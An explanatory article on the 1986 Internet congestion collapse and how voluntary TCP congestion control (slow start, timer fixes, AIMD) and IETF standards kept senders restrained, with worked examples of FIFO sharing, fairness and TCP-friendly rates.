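# Internet congestion collapse and voluntary congestion control as a precedent for automated agents

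## Packets, queues and selfish senders

Congestion control keeps the traffic on a computer network within what its links can carry. On the Internet, most of this work is done by the computers that send the data. Each runs a congestion control algorithm, which raises or lowers its sending rate in response to signs of congestion. In 1986, parts of the Internet fell into congestion collapse, a lasting state in which a network is busy but delivers little useful data. Throughput in the early episodes dropped by three orders of magnitude, according to Systems Approach's newsletter article *How Congestion Control Saved the Internet*. Engineers responded with software that slows a sender down when the network is congested, and present methods descend from it. For decades, most computers ran such software even though almost nothing forced them to. Because the senders were programs working for owners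 with competing interests, this history is a precedent, of a sort, for other automated agents that share a scarce resource.

### How data crosses the Internet

The early telephone network reserved a circuit for each call, and nobody else could use that capacity until the call ended. The Internet does not reserve capacity for each sender. A sending computer splits its data into small blocks called packets, each carrying the address of its destination. Routers, the machines that join one link to the next, read the address and pass each packet along. *Congestion Control for Best-Effort Service* (Lefelhocz, Lyles and colleagues, 1996) explains that computer traffic comes in bursts, so reserved capacity would lie idle much of the time, while shared capacity stays in use. Shared links are occasionally overloaded when many senders burst at once, because peak demand is so far above average demand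 that building for it is uneconomical. The network makes its "best effort" to deliver every packet but does not guarantee when, or whether, it will arrive.

When packets reach a router faster than the outgoing link can carry them, the router holds the surplus in a queue. Routers usually send queued packets in the order they arrived, a rule called first in, first out (FIFO). If the queue is full when a packet arrives, the router drops that packet. A flow is the set of packets belonging to one connection between two computers, and the bottleneck is the link whose capacity limits the flows that cross it.

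Most applications need all their data to arrive, and the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP) recovers what is lost. The current standard, Eddy's *Transmission Control Protocol (TCP)*, describes a reliable, in-order stream of bytes. The sender numbers the bytes, the receiver returns acknowledgements giving the number of the next byte it expects, and the sender retransmits any that are lost. The round-trip time is the time from sending a packet to receiving its acknowledgement.

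Round-trip time affects speed as well as repair. If a sender transmits one packet and waits for the acknowledgement before sending the next, its throughput is proportional to packet size divided by round-trip time, according to InformIT. With 1,500-byte packets and a round trip of a tenth of a second, it can send only 15,000 bytes a second, however fast the link. TCP senders therefore keep many packets in transit at once. The congestion window is the amount of unacknowledged data a sender allows itself to have in the network. Average throughput is roughly the average window divided by the round-trip time, so doubling the window on an idle path doubles the sender's rate.

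The other common protocol, the User Datagram Protocol (UDP), lets programs exchange messages with a minimum of mechanism and no guarantee of delivery (Postel, 1980, *User Datagram Protocol*). It has no acknowledgements and no window, so an application that uses UDP has to supply its own rule for slowing down or go without one.

A network could require computers to request capacity before they transmit. Asynchronous Transfer Mode, a rival technology of the 1980s and 1990s, worked this way. Systems Approach argues that the Internet's designers ruled this out because they wanted no central management of resources and wanted to join networks of every kind, including those with no means of refusing traffic. The sending computer alone therefore controls how many packets enter the network, though routers still control which packet goes next and which are dropped.

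A TCP sender has only its own acknowledgements, losses and round-trip times to go by, and it must fit in with other flows it can't see, according to the course text *Transport and Congestion Control*. Duke and Fairhurst write in *Specifying New Congestion Control Algorithms* that the standard algorithms increase their sending rate until the queue at the bottleneck fills and packets are lost. Their document is the current guidance from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the Internet's technical standards. After a loss, the sender slows down if its software includes that step.

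### What a first-in-first-out queue rewards

Suppose a link can carry 9 units of traffic a second. Sender A offers it 2 units, B offers 4 and C offers 10, which makes 16 in all, and none of them reacts to losses. If their packets arrive well mixed, each sender gets through the same fraction of what it sends, 9/16. A delivers about 1.1 units, B about 2.3 and C about 5.6. In general, with capacity *C* and offered rates *r*, sender *i* receives

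*C* × *rᵢ* / (*r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *rₙ*)

whenever the total exceeds the capacity.

If 37 of the 100 packets waiting in a router's first-in, first-out (FIFO) queue belong to one connection and 63 to another, the next 100 packets to leave will be split 37 to 63. The textbook chapter *Dynamics of TCP* gives the general rule that, in the steady state, a connection's share of a FIFO queue equals its share of the link's bandwidth. Senders therefore compete for bandwidth by competing for places in the queue, which they gain by sending packets.

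The same formula shows what happens when one sender changes its rate and the others do not.

| Offered by A, B, C | Delivered for A, B, C |
|---|---|
| 2, 4, 10 | 1.1, 2.3, 5.6 |
| 4, 4, 10 (A doubles its rate) | 2.0, 2.0, 5.0 |
| 2, 4, 5 (C halves its rate) | 1.6, 3.3, 4.1 |

A initially wanted to send less than a third of the link's capacity and still lost seven packets in every sixteen. If A doubles its rate, it gets 2 units through, as much as it first wanted to send, but B and C get less through. If C halves its rate, it loses more than a quarter of its delivered traffic, and A and B gain all of it. A sender that shows restraint, meaning that it lowers its own rate when nothing compels it to, therefore loses throughput to the others. *Analysis and Simulation of a Fair Queueing Algorithm* (Demers, Keshav and Shenker, 1989) points out that a single source that sends fast enough can take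 an arbitrarily high fraction of the line.

### How overload destroys throughput

The link delivers 9 units in every row of the table, so with a single link, greedy senders take capacity from modest ones but waste none of it. Waste appears when packets cross more than one link, because a packet can use capacity on the first link and then be dropped at the second.

*On Packet Switches With Infinite Storage* (Nagle, 1985), a memorandum written at Ford Aerospace the year before the collapse, describes an extreme version of this. Most work on congestion at the time concerned routers that ran out of memory, but Nagle considered a router with unlimited memory. Each packet carries a lifetime, then 15 seconds by default, which every router must reduce by at least one second. A router discards any packet whose lifetime reaches zero. If packets keep arriving faster than they can leave, the queue grows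 until the wait is as long as the lifetime. From then on, packets at the head of the queue have either expired, in which case the router discards them, or have one second left, in which case it sends them. The next router subtracts one second from each packet it receives, gets zero, and discards that packet too. The first link is always busy, but no packets reach their destination.

A router with four of the 56-kilobit links of the day needs only 420,000 bytes of memory for this. Nagle also tested the effect on a real network by feeding a 9,600-baud line from a much faster Ethernet, which built up a queue of 916 packets. The TCP connection supplying the load failed before the queue reached the lifetime limit, so this first experiment showed the queue growing but not the final state in which every packet expires. That state follows by arithmetic as long as the senders do not slow down.

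This and the FIFO rule lead to Nagle's central claim that the best strategy for each host (a computer attached to the network) is "strongly suboptimal for the network as a whole". A host can normally get more bandwidth by sending more, but when all hosts do this, total throughput falls, possibly to nothing.

### The game between senders

Economists call this pattern the tragedy of the commons, after Garrett Hardin's 1968 essay. Each herder who grazes one more animal on common land keeps the whole gain, but everyone shares the damage to the pasture, so the herders overgraze it even though all of them would be better off with fewer animals. Bandwidth on a FIFO link is a commons in this sense.

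A table in Park's university course notes, *Congestion Control*, sets out the logic exactly. Alice and Bob share a link, and each can either restrain their sending rate or not. The entries are throughputs in megabits per second, with Alice's first.

| | Bob restrained | Bob unrestrained |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice restrained** | 5, 5 | 1, 9 |
| **Alice unrestrained** | 9, 1 | 3, 3 |

If Bob is restrained, Alice gets 5 if she is restrained too and 9 if she isn't. If Bob is unrestrained, she gets 1 if she is restrained and 3 if she isn't. Alice therefore does better unrestrained whatever Bob does, and the same is true for Bob, so they end up with 3 each. This is the only Nash equilibrium in the table, meaning a set of choices from which no participant gains by changing its own choice alone. Both would prefer to get 5 each, but that requires both of them to be restrained.

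The price of anarchy measures the loss from selfish play as the ratio of the total in the worst Nash equilibrium to the best possible total. Here the equilibrium delivers 6 and the best outcome 10, a ratio of 0.6, so selfish play loses two-fifths of what the link could have carried. The figures are invented for teaching, and the case where both senders get 3 assumes the kind of waste that Nagle described. Without that waste, the senders would still compete for shares, but the total would not fall.

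In game theory, players who meet repeatedly can sustain cooperation by answering a selfish move with a selfish move, and Park considers repeated games the most relevant kind for greedy TCP senders. But it is difficult for a TCP sender to target its retaliation, because it cannot tell from a lost packet which other sender caused the loss, and the flows it meets at a bottleneck one day may be gone the next.

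"Selfish" here is shorthand for software that someone has tuned to benefit only its own user, since a computer itself has no stake in its throughput.

### Nagle's remedies

Nagle sorted the cures for a tragedy of the commons into cooperative, authoritarian and market ones. In a cooperative solution everyone agrees to behave well, which he thought adequate for a small number of players but likely to break down as the number grows. An authoritarian solution orders everyone to behave well. It works where behaviour is easy to monitor and fails where the definition of good behaviour is subtle. A market solution, which need not involve money, changes the rules so that what is best for each player is also best for all. His own proposal, in which routers serve each host's packets in turn, counts as a market solution because it removes the gain from sending more.

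Good behaviour on a computer network is subtle. Nagle had earlier asked that a well-behaved TCP wait at least one current round-trip time before retransmitting, and that it reduce its outstanding packets when the network reports congestion. Both depend on timers and counts inside the sender, which a router cannot inspect. An order to behave well would therefore be hard to police. A cooperative agreement would have the same problem, and it would also be hard to put social pressure on people scattered across a distributed system.

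Nagle observed that in this commons, unlike a pasture, the player "is a computer executing a preprogrammed strategy". This did little to reassure him, since a programmer can write the strategy to favour that one computer regardless of the network. Automatic redialling devices already caused a similar problem in telephony. When a call failed on an overloaded exchange, they called again at once and added to the overload. Some countries, including Brazil, had banned the devices, with a success that depended on how much power the authorities had over the users. Nagle expected commercial competition to create the same problem in transport protocols, as vendors tuned them for the single host at the network's expense, and he already saw signs of it in the software of one popular workstation manufacturer.

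### The puzzle

Others repeated the forecast for more than a decade. In 1989, Demers and colleagues thought it unrealistic to expect every computer to run any given algorithm, partly because individuals might change the one on their own machine. In 1996, Lefelhocz and colleagues acknowledged that cooperation had mostly held so far. They credited the etiquette of a small, close-knit community and the spread of the UNIX operating system, which included the standard algorithm, but expected neither to last on a public, commercial Internet. Floyd and Fall wrote in *Promoting the Use of End-to-End Congestion Control in the Internet* (1998) that it was no longer possible to rely on all developers to include congestion control in their applications.

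The community did grow too large for etiquette to hold it together, and the standards never controlled what could be deployed. Duke and Fairhurst note that CUBIC, for years the default algorithm in Linux, and BBR, which Google developed, both came into wide use before the IETF had reviewed them. Yet both are congestion control algorithms, so companies still chose to restrain their software, though with different designs, when they were free to ship it without any restraint. The general collapse that Bob Metcalfe, the inventor of Ethernet, predicted in 1995 did not happen either, but the Internet's continued operation is weak evidence about why senders behave well, or even about how often their behaviour is tested.

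One explanation for senders' restraint is that standards and defaults produce it, since few people ever choose a congestion control algorithm and most use the one that comes with their operating system. IETF's *CC Guidelines* (2023) repeats an earlier standard's point that fair sharing depends on compatible algorithms. Another explanation is that restraint serves the sender, because a flow that floods its own path loses and delays its own packets. Advocates of enforcement reply that goodwill was never a safe foundation and that routers must do the sharing themselves. A mathematical account treats restrained senders as jointly solving an optimisation problem, in which each responds to a congestion price, a signal such as a loss rate that indicates how scarce a link's capacity is. Critics of measuring fairness flow by flow hold that it should depend on the congestion each user causes, and that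 a user whose every flow is well behaved may still be taking far too much. Senders may also now seldom compete at all, since many flows are so short that they finish before they meet any congestion.

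## The 1986 collapse and the repair of TCP

### Nagle's warning

In Nagle's example of a router with unlimited memory, packets expired while they waited. In the 1986 collapse, by contrast, senders filled the network with copies of packets that were still on their way. Nagle's *Congestion Control in IP/TCP Internetworks* (1984) had already described this mechanism and named it congestion collapse.

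Ford Aerospace, Nagle's employer, ran the only private long-haul TCP network of the time, with links ranging from 1,200 to 10 million bits per second. Ford could not afford as much spare capacity as the ARPANET, the US Defense Department's research network, had. Its long-distance links were therefore heavily loaded at peak times, and packets commonly took several seconds to cross them. As a result, Ford's engineers ran into the problem early.

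The trouble starts with the retransmission timer. A TCP sender starts this timer when it transmits a packet. If the timer runs out before the acknowledgement arrives, the sender treats the packet as lost and sends a copy. The timer has to be longer than the round-trip time, which the sender estimates from recent measurements.

Suppose a large file transfer begins and quickly lengthens a router's queue. The round-trip time rises faster than the other senders can update their estimates, and once it exceeds their timers, they send copies of packets that are still waiting in the queue. The copies lengthen the queue further, so more timers run out. Eventually the queue is full and the router drops packets, which the senders must also retransmit. If a sender's timer stays at 2 seconds while the round trip has grown to 7, the sender transmits the same packet at 0, 2, 4 and 6 seconds before the first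 acknowledgement can reach it, so at most a quarter of its traffic is useful.

This state is stable even after the burst that started it ends, because the duplicates keep the queue full, the full queue keeps the round-trip time above the timers, and the timers produce more duplicates. Nagle's team deliberately pushed the Ford network into this condition, and it stayed there. Adding memory to the routers would delay the first drops but would not help, because the round-trip time could then grow even longer and duplicates would make up a larger fraction of the traffic.

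The ARPANET had escaped congestion collapse so far because it had spare capacity and because its switches, called interface message processors or IMPs, could hold back a host that sent too much. Neither protection was reliable once traffic passed through gateways, as routers between networks were then called. In late 1983, a bug made one ARPANET host retransmit the same packet as fast as the network would accept it. Ford's gateway sent the host a stream of "source quench" messages, the standard request to slow down, but the faulty software ignored them. Ford was effectively cut off from the ARPANET for several hours, until the host crashed.

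### October 1986

By the autumn of 1986, users were complaining and nobody was sure of the cause. On 1 October, Dennis Perry of DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, sent a mailing list the message *Congestion in the Arpanet* (Perry, 1986). He mentioned much conjecture about the network's performance and passed on information from BBN, which maintained the ARPANET. Two weeks later, BBN gave the Internet's engineers a talk on the subject, listed in *Proceedings of the 15-17 October 1986 Joint Meeting* (Gross, 1986). A routing change that month also moved some traffic onto another long-distance network to relieve the ARPANET, according to the *Internet Monthly Report* (Westine, 1986).

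*Congestion Avoidance and Control* (Jacobson, 1988) reports the best-known measurement of the collapse. Van Jacobson worked at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory, 400 yards and three IMP hops from the University of California at Berkeley. In October 1986, throughput between the two sites fell from 32 kilobits per second to 40 bits per second, a factor of 800. At that rate, a packet carrying 512 bytes of data takes more than a minute and a half to send.

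Later accounts give other figures. ESnet's *Unjamming the Information Superhighway and saving the Internet* puts the low point at 320 bits per second, which is eight times the 1988 figure of 40, so someone may have confused bits with bytes. In an interview for the Internet Hall of Fame's *Van Jacobson Denies Averting Internet Meltdown in 1980s* (2012), Jacobson dated the trouble to 1985 and recalled a rate of about one bit per second between two gateways in the same room. The 1988 figure is the closest in time to the events, but it describes a single path.

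The trouble extended well beyond Berkeley. IETF's *Gateway Congestion Control Survey* (1991) reports that several times in 1986 and 1987, many widely dispersed sites slowed down or lost service simultaneously for prolonged periods. BBN responded by adding link capacity. After rereading the minutes of an engineering meeting, Partridge (2004) recalled in *Global congestion collapse* that BBN also upgraded the ARPANET's switch software after a collapse around January 1987. Another collapse followed that April.

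It is less clear how close the Internet came to failing altogether. ESnet describes a network facing imminent collapse, where mail that used to arrive in minutes took a day. Jacobson told the Internet Hall of Fame that the faults were performance problems, which "weren't going to cause total disaster". Both accounts can be true if the network was often close to useless at the affected sites but never stopped everywhere.

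### The conservation of packets

Jacobson investigated with Mike Karels, who maintained the Berkeley version of the UNIX operating system. They suspected its TCP software, and Jacobson wrote a tool that printed packets as they crossed the network. The output showed that a sender that lost one packet out of twelve would resend all twelve. According to ESnet, the two spent months asking why the network was failing before they asked how it had ever worked.

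Their answer was a principle they called the conservation of packets. Once a connection is running steadily with a full window of data in transit, it should put a new packet into the network only when an old one has left. The number of packets in transit then stays constant, so the connection can't make a queue keep growing.

Acknowledgements make this possible even if the sender knows nothing about the path. Packets leave the bottleneck no faster than it can carry them, so they reach the receiver spaced at the bottleneck's rate. The receiver's acknowledgements travel back with the same spacing. If the sender transmits one packet for each acknowledgement, it automatically sends at the bottleneck's rate, whether that is 1,200 bits per second or many millions. Jacobson called such a protocol "self clocking".

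Packet conservation can fail in only three ways, and Jacobson and Karels had a remedy for each. The connection may never reach a steady state, the sender may inject a new packet before an old one has left, or the path may lack the resources for that steady state.

**Slow start** deals with the first failure. A new connection has no acknowledgements to pace it, and the old software sent a whole window at once. A host on a 10-megabit Ethernet could send eight packets to the gateway of a 56-kilobit ARPANET link at about 200 times the rate the link could carry. With slow start, the sender sets its congestion window to one packet when it starts, or restarts after a loss, and adds one packet for each acknowledgement of new data. One acknowledgement allows two packets, and their two acknowledgements allow four. Despite the name, the window grows quickly. It doubles every round trip and reaches *W*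 packets after log₂ *W* round trips, so a window of 32 takes five. The sender never transmits at more than twice the rate the path can carry.

**A better timer** deals with the second failure, since a sender that retransmits too early adds a packet before the old one has left. Under the original TCP specification, a sender kept a running average *R* of the round-trip time, updated it with each new measurement *M*, and set the timer to twice the average:

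*R* ← 0.9*R* + 0.1*M*, timer = 2*R*

As a network approaches full load, delays become both longer and more variable. Jacobson calculated that the fixed multiplier of 2 could cope with loads of at most 30%. In the collapse of April 1987 the ARPANET was running at 75% of capacity, where round-trip times could be expected to vary by a factor of sixteen. The new timer therefore tracked the variation as well as the average. With *A* for the average and *D* for the typical size of the error in predicting the next measurement, the sender computes

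error = *M* − *A*

*A* ← *A* + error/8

*D* ← *D* + (|error| − *D*)/4

timer = *A* + 4*D*

On a path with an average round-trip time of 1 second and a typical error of 0.1 seconds, the new timer is 1.4 seconds and the old one is 2, so the sender detects a real loss sooner under the new rule. If the typical error rises to 0.5 seconds, the new timer becomes 3 seconds. The old one stays at 2, and the sender would start resending packets that are only late.

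The August 1988 paper used 2*D*. Jacobson and Karels's revised *Congestion Avoidance and Control* (November 1988) changed this because of experience with slow dial-up lines. On such a line, the round-trip time can double with each round of slow start, and *A* + 2*D* then exactly equals the next round trip, leaving no margin.

If a retransmitted packet also goes unacknowledged, the sender must choose how long to wait before trying again. Jacobson and Karels required **exponential backoff**, which multiplies the wait by a constant factor each time, for example by doubling it. They cited a result that backoff that grows more slowly does not work in general, because a sender cannot know how many others are competing with it. Jacobson and Karels omitted the proof and argued from the theory of linear systems, where stable systems settle down exponentially.

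### Congestion avoidance

Only the third failure calls for restraint. The timer and slow start stop a sender from wasting packets, but several well-timed senders can still exceed the link's capacity together, and at least one of them then has to reduce its window.

Jacobson and Karels used packet loss as the sign that the network was congested. On most paths, damage in transit destroyed far fewer than one packet in a hundred, so with a reliable timer, a timeout nearly always meant that a queue had overflowed. Raj Jain's group at Digital Equipment Corporation had proposed a cleaner signal, a bit that gateways would set in the packet header before their queues overflowed, but every gateway would have needed new software to set it. Jacobson told Jain in a November 1987 email, reproduced by Braden (1994) in *Is there a log?*, that he wanted something to deploy "immediately and incrementally",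 without changing hundreds of gateways. Packet loss met that requirement because every sender could already detect it. Source quench messages were also available, but Jacobson (1988), in *more on tcp congestion control*, called them a disaster, partly because they went preferentially to hosts with the smallest windows.

The rule for the window *W*, counted in packets, is

on a timeout: *W* ← *W*/2

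on each acknowledgement of new data: *W* ← *W* + 1/*W*

A window of *W* packets produces about *W* acknowledgements per round trip, so the second line adds roughly one packet per round trip. The scheme is called additive increase, multiplicative decrease (AIMD).

In practice the sender combines it with slow start. If a timeout occurs at a window of 16 packets, the sender records 8 as a threshold and drops the window to 1. The window then doubles each round trip, to 2, 4 and 8, and after that grows by one packet at a time, to 9, 10, 11 and so on, until the next loss. A full queue drops packets when senders send too much, but a sender gets no signal when another flow finishes and leaves capacity unused, so it has to keep testing for more.

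Jacobson derived the decrease from a simple model of the queue. In a congested network, part of the load in each interval is left over from the one before, so the queue grows exponentially. Senders must cut back at least as fast, which they can do by reducing their windows by a fixed fraction each time. Jacobson called his reasoning for choosing one half "hand-waving". During slow start, half the current window is the largest size known to have worked. Later, a loss probably means that a second flow has joined a link that one flow had to itself, so each should now have half.

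A sender that reduces its window by a fraction should not also increase it by a fraction, because exponential growth soon overshoots, and a network is easy to saturate but slow to recover. Jacobson stated "without justification" that small constant increases were best. He had copied the policy from Jain after hearing him present it.

### Why AIMD leads to equal shares

Chiu and Jain gave the justification in *Analysis of the Increase and Decrease Algorithms for Congestion Avoidance* (1989). They considered users who share one bottleneck and learn only whether it is overloaded. Each user knows its own rate but not the capacity, the number of other users or their rates. They asked which rules for adjusting rates would lead from any starting allocation to full use of the link and equal shares.

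Take a link of capacity 10 and two flows that start at 2 and 8. Both halve when the link is full, then both grow by equal small steps until it is full again. Chiu and Jain measured fairness with the index

(*x*₁ + … + *xₙ*)² / (*n*(*x*₁² + … + *xₙ*²))

which equals 1 when all *n* users have the same rate and 1/*n* when one user has everything.

| | First flow | Second flow | Gap | Fairness index |
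|---|---|---|---|---|
| Link full | 2 | 8 | 6 | 0.74 |
| Both halve | 1 | 4 | 3 | 0.74 |
| Both add 2.5, link full | 3.5 | 6.5 | 3 | 0.92 |
| Both halve | 1.75 | 3.25 | 1.5 | 0.92 |
| Both add 2.5, link full | 4.25 | 5.75 | 1.5 | 0.98 |

Halving cuts the larger flow by more, and both flows then grow by the same amount. The gap between them therefore halves in every cycle, and their rates approach 5 and 5, even though neither sender has information about the fair share.

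Other combinations do not equalize the two rates. If both flows add and subtract constant amounts, the gap between them stays at 6. If both increase and decrease by multiplication, the second flow always has four times the rate of the first. Multiplicative increase with additive decrease makes the rates less equal. Subtracting 1 from each flow gives 1 and 7, and scaling these up to fill the link gives 1.25 and 8.75. Chiu and Jain proved that, among linear rules that use only the overload signal, the decrease must be multiplicative and the increase must include an additive part. A purely additive increase reaches fairness fastest.

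The proof assumes that all users receive the same signal at the same moment and respond before the next one, whereas real flows have different round-trip times and lose packets at different moments. Chiu and Jain listed delayed and asynchronous feedback among the open questions. The model also assumes that users "cooperate with the system".

AIMD divides a link equally among senders who all follow it, but it doesn't protect them from one who doesn't. Suppose that, in the same example, the second flow keeps increasing its rate but never halves it. The first drops from 2 to 1, which frees one unit, and the two flows split that unit as they grow. The rates become 1.5 and 8.5, then about 1.1 and 8.9. The first flow loses a quarter of its rate in each cycle and approaches zero.

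### The tests of 1988

Jacobson tested congestion avoidance with four overlapping transfers. Four machines at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory each sent a megabyte to a different machine at the university, starting three seconds apart. All the traffic crossed one 230.4-kilobit microwave link, which could carry about 25 kilobytes of data per second and had a queue of 50 packets. Each sender had a window of 32 packets, so any two could overflow the queue. Jacobson chose these conditions to provoke congestion, but they were realistic. With the default settings then in use, two simultaneous connections between Berkeley and MIT would exceed what the ARPANET allowed in transit between the two sites.

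| | Without congestion avoidance | With congestion avoidance |
|---|---|---|
| Packets sent | about 11,000 | 8,281 |
| Retransmissions | about 4,000 | 89 |
| Rates of the four transfers (KBps) | 8, 5, 5, 0.5 | 8, 8, 4.5, 4.5 |
| Capacity lost (KBps) | about 6 | none |

The old senders together offered the link 25% more than it could carry. If they had retransmitted only the packets that the router dropped, the link would still have delivered its full 25 KBps as useful data, and their behaviour would have been, as Jacobson put it, "anti-social but not self-destructive". Instead, a quarter of the link's capacity carried copies of packets that did not need retransmitting.

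The test changed all four senders together, so it measured what a group gains when everyone adopts the new code. It did not include the case that matters most for voluntary restraint, in which one restrained sender shares the network with three unrestrained ones.

A separate test examined a single connection. Two Sun workstations on different Ethernets communicated over a link with 20 KBps available. The sender's window was 32 packets, but Jacobson and Karels noted that the bottleneck gateway had room for only 30. With the old software, the opening burst set off a cycle of retransmission that never ended. The sender transmitted almost everything at least twice, and some of the data five times, and achieved 7 KBps. Jacobson then repeated the transfer with slow start, on the same path and at the same time of day. The sender spent two seconds opening its window and then ran at the full 20 KBps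 without wasting any bandwidth on retransmissions. It averaged 16 KBps over the short trace and would have averaged 19 over a minute, while the old sender would have stayed at 7 however long it ran.

The owner of that machine therefore more than doubled its speed by changing its own software, without any changes to the gateways or other owners' machines. This gave owners a reason to install the new code, which spread with Berkeley's UNIX. But the gain came from slow start, which kept the sender from overloading its own path, so it doesn't show that halving the window benefits a sender when competing senders don't halve theirs.

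Congestion avoidance could slightly reduce a sender's own throughput on paths that lost packets for reasons other than congestion. Satnet, a satellite network, had random losses of about 1%. In an email that Braden reproduced, Jacobson calculated that ordinary TCP could use at most 56% of the Satnet channel and the new TCP at most 49%, because the new TCP slowed down in response to these random losses. Jacobson considered the difference negligible.

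When all four senders in the first test ran the new code, they still got unequal shares of the link. Two got 8 KBps and two got 4.5. The slower pair were sending to machines with older software, which acknowledged packets in batches of five to seven. Each batch released a burst of packets, and bursts overflow queues more easily. These senders therefore lost packets at more than three times the rate of the others and halved their windows more often. Jacobson wrote that algorithms in the sending and receiving computers could keep traffic within the network's capacity but could not ensure that flows shared it fairly, because only the gateways, where the flows converge, have enough information to do so.

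## The view that standards and defaults keep senders restrained

One account of why restraint lasted is that a small group of engineers agreed on how a sender should behave, the makers of operating systems shipped that behaviour as the default, and written standards kept later designs close to it. Sally Floyd, a network researcher in Berkeley, and the IETF have made the fullest case for this account. Floyd (1999), in *On the Evolution of End-to-end Congestion Control in the Internet*, called it the "co-operative" view and wrote, "It has mostly worked so far, but how well will it scale?" She also wanted routers to discourage senders that did not slow down, so she did not think convention was enough by itself.

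### From Berkeley's code to a written rule

Engineers wrote the congestion control code before a rule required it. In a February 1988 email that Braden reproduced, Jacobson reported that he and Karels had put six new algorithms into the Berkeley TCP. He said outside testers had tried it, including Phil Karn, whose public question about congestion control had prompted the email. Engineers had discussed the changes on the IETF's mailing list, and Jacobson believed that Sun Microsystems would ship the new TCP in version 4.0 of its operating system. Slow start and congestion avoidance were easy to adopt because each took only three lines of code and one new variable.

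Berkeley's UNIX had become the de facto standard on the ARPANET, according to the Internet Hall of Fame. Engineers could therefore slow down a large part of the network's senders by persuading a few programmers, and the machines' owners did not have to do anything. An owner who wanted a more aggressive TCP would have had to learn that the algorithm existed and then alter the operating system.

The IETF's *Requirements for Internet Hosts* (1989) then made congestion control mandatory for TCP. It is usually cited as RFC 1122, after the Requests for Comments series in which the IETF publishes its standards. It requires slow start combined with congestion avoidance ("A TCP MUST implement this algorithm"), as well as the new timer and exponential backoff. Implementers had to consult Jacobson's 1988 paper for the window rule itself.

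The IETF published its own description only in 1997, as RFC 2001, *TCP Slow Start, Congestion Avoidance, Fast Retransmit, and Fast Recovery Algorithms*. The document takes much of its text from two textbooks and refers readers to the source code of a later Berkeley release. Programmers had added two of the four algorithms, fast retransmit and fast recovery, since 1989. With these, a sender that receives three duplicate acknowledgements resends the missing packet at once and halves its window, instead of waiting for a timeout and starting again from one packet. Engineers call this version TCP Reno.

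The IETF's *TCP Congestion Control* (1999) allows a sender to be more conservative than the standard algorithms, but the sender "MUST NOT be more aggressive".

### Why Floyd asked every protocol to hold back

These rules covered TCP, but by the late 1990s a growing number of applications, such as streaming audio and video, used UDP and were not required to slow down. *Congestion Control Principles* (Floyd, 2000) extended the argument to all of them. The IETF adopted it as RFC 2914, a Best Current Practice.

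Floyd was most concerned about a new kind of congestion collapse. She expected the network to fill with packets that crossed one congested link only for a router to drop them at the next, whereas in 1986 it had filled with unnecessary copies of packets. In her simulation, three TCP flows and one UDP flow shared a 1.5 Mbps link. The UDP flow then had to cross a final 128 kbps link, with about 9% of the shared link's capacity.

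| UDP sent | UDP delivered | TCP delivered | Total delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 98.5 | 99.2 |
| 8.8 | 8.4 | 87.1 | 95.5 |
| 52.6 | 8.4 | 38.1 | 46.4 |
| 131.5 | 8.4 | 2.4 | 10.7 |

Once the UDP sender fills its final link, it gains nothing by sending faster, yet it can push the TCP flows almost to zero. It could slow down to that link's capacity without losing anything. Convention can easily restrain a sender in a case like this, because the programmer only has to know that the problem exists.

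Fairness is harder, because a sender does gain by being more aggressive. Floyd feared that a vendor would make its algorithm more aggressive to advertise a "faster TCP", and that rivals would respond in kind until there was effectively no congestion avoidance. Browser makers could start a similar spiral without changing TCP, by having their browsers open several connections to the same server. If one browser opens four connections and another opens one, and all five flows get equal shares, the first browser gets 80% of the link. In her 1999 talk, Floyd observed that many browsers did open four. Under the web standard published that June, they were supposed to open no more than two.

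Floyd's remaining reason for congestion control was the sender's own performance. When few flows share a link, a flow can reduce its own delay and losses by slowing down. On a link with a great many flows, slowing down hardly changes either, so this reason is weakest where the most senders compete.

Floyd also argued that a few cheating flows pose little risk to the Internet as a whole, and that the danger would come from software that many computers ran. If she was right, a convention only has to bind the people who write widely used software, who are far fewer than the people who use it.

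### What counts as TCP-friendly

An application that does not use TCP needs a standard of comparison. Floyd and Fall call a flow TCP-friendly if it sends no faster than a standard TCP connection would in the same circumstances. For a long transfer, the limit is approximately

rate = (packet size / round-trip time) × 1.22 / √*p*

where *p* is the fraction of packets lost.

*The Macroscopic Behavior of the TCP Congestion Avoidance Algorithm* (Mathis, Semke and colleagues, 1997) derives the relation between TCP's sending rate and its loss rate from AIMD. Suppose losses come at regular intervals, one in every 1/*p* packets. The window grows from *W*/2 to *W* by one packet per round trip, and then a loss halves it. Each cycle takes *W*/2 round trips with an average window of 3*W*/4, so it delivers 3*W*²/8 packets. That number must equal 1/*p*, which gives *W* = √(8/(3*p*)) and an average window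 of √(3/2)/√*p*, so the sender transmits about 1.22/√*p* packets per round trip.

With 1,460-byte packets, a round trip of 100 milliseconds and a loss rate of 1%, the average window is 1.22/0.1 = 12.2 packets. Each packet holds 11,680 bits, so the sender transmits about 142,000 bits every tenth of a second, or 1.4 Mbps. On this path, a 1 Mbps video stream is TCP-friendly but a 3 Mbps stream is not. If the loss rate rises to 4%, the limit falls to 0.7 Mbps, and the 1 Mbps stream must also slow down to remain TCP-friendly.

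TCP-friendly flows do not necessarily get equal shares of bandwidth. With the same loss rate but a round trip of 20 milliseconds, the limit is 7.1 Mbps, five times that in the original example. The formula's constant also varies. Many receivers acknowledge only every second packet, which reduces the constant to 0.87 and the limit in the original example to 1.0 Mbps. When Mathis and colleagues measured real transfers to two Internet sites, the best-fitting constants were 0.70 and 0.91. The formula fails for short transfers, which finish before the cycle settles, and for heavy losses, where timeouts dominate.

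The limit becomes impractical on fast links. To reach 10 gigabits per second with the same packet size and 100-millisecond round trip, a standard TCP flow could lose only about one packet in 5 billion, or one every hour and a half. Designers of faster algorithms therefore had a technical reason to depart from the formula, whatever they thought of fairness. In *Deprecating The TCP Macroscopic Model*, Mathis and Mahdavi expect their formula to be obsolete soon because BBR does not follow its assumptions.

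### What the IETF asks now

In RFC 9743, published in March 2025, Duke and Fairhurst ask the designers of a new congestion control algorithm for evidence about how it behaves. If congestion persists, senders using the algorithm should stop or fall back to one packet per round trip and then space the packets exponentially further apart. The senders should also avoid long queues and high losses. The designers must test the algorithm against the standard ones, for short and long flows, and assess whether it could starve other flows. They should also examine what happens when some senders or receivers do not comply.

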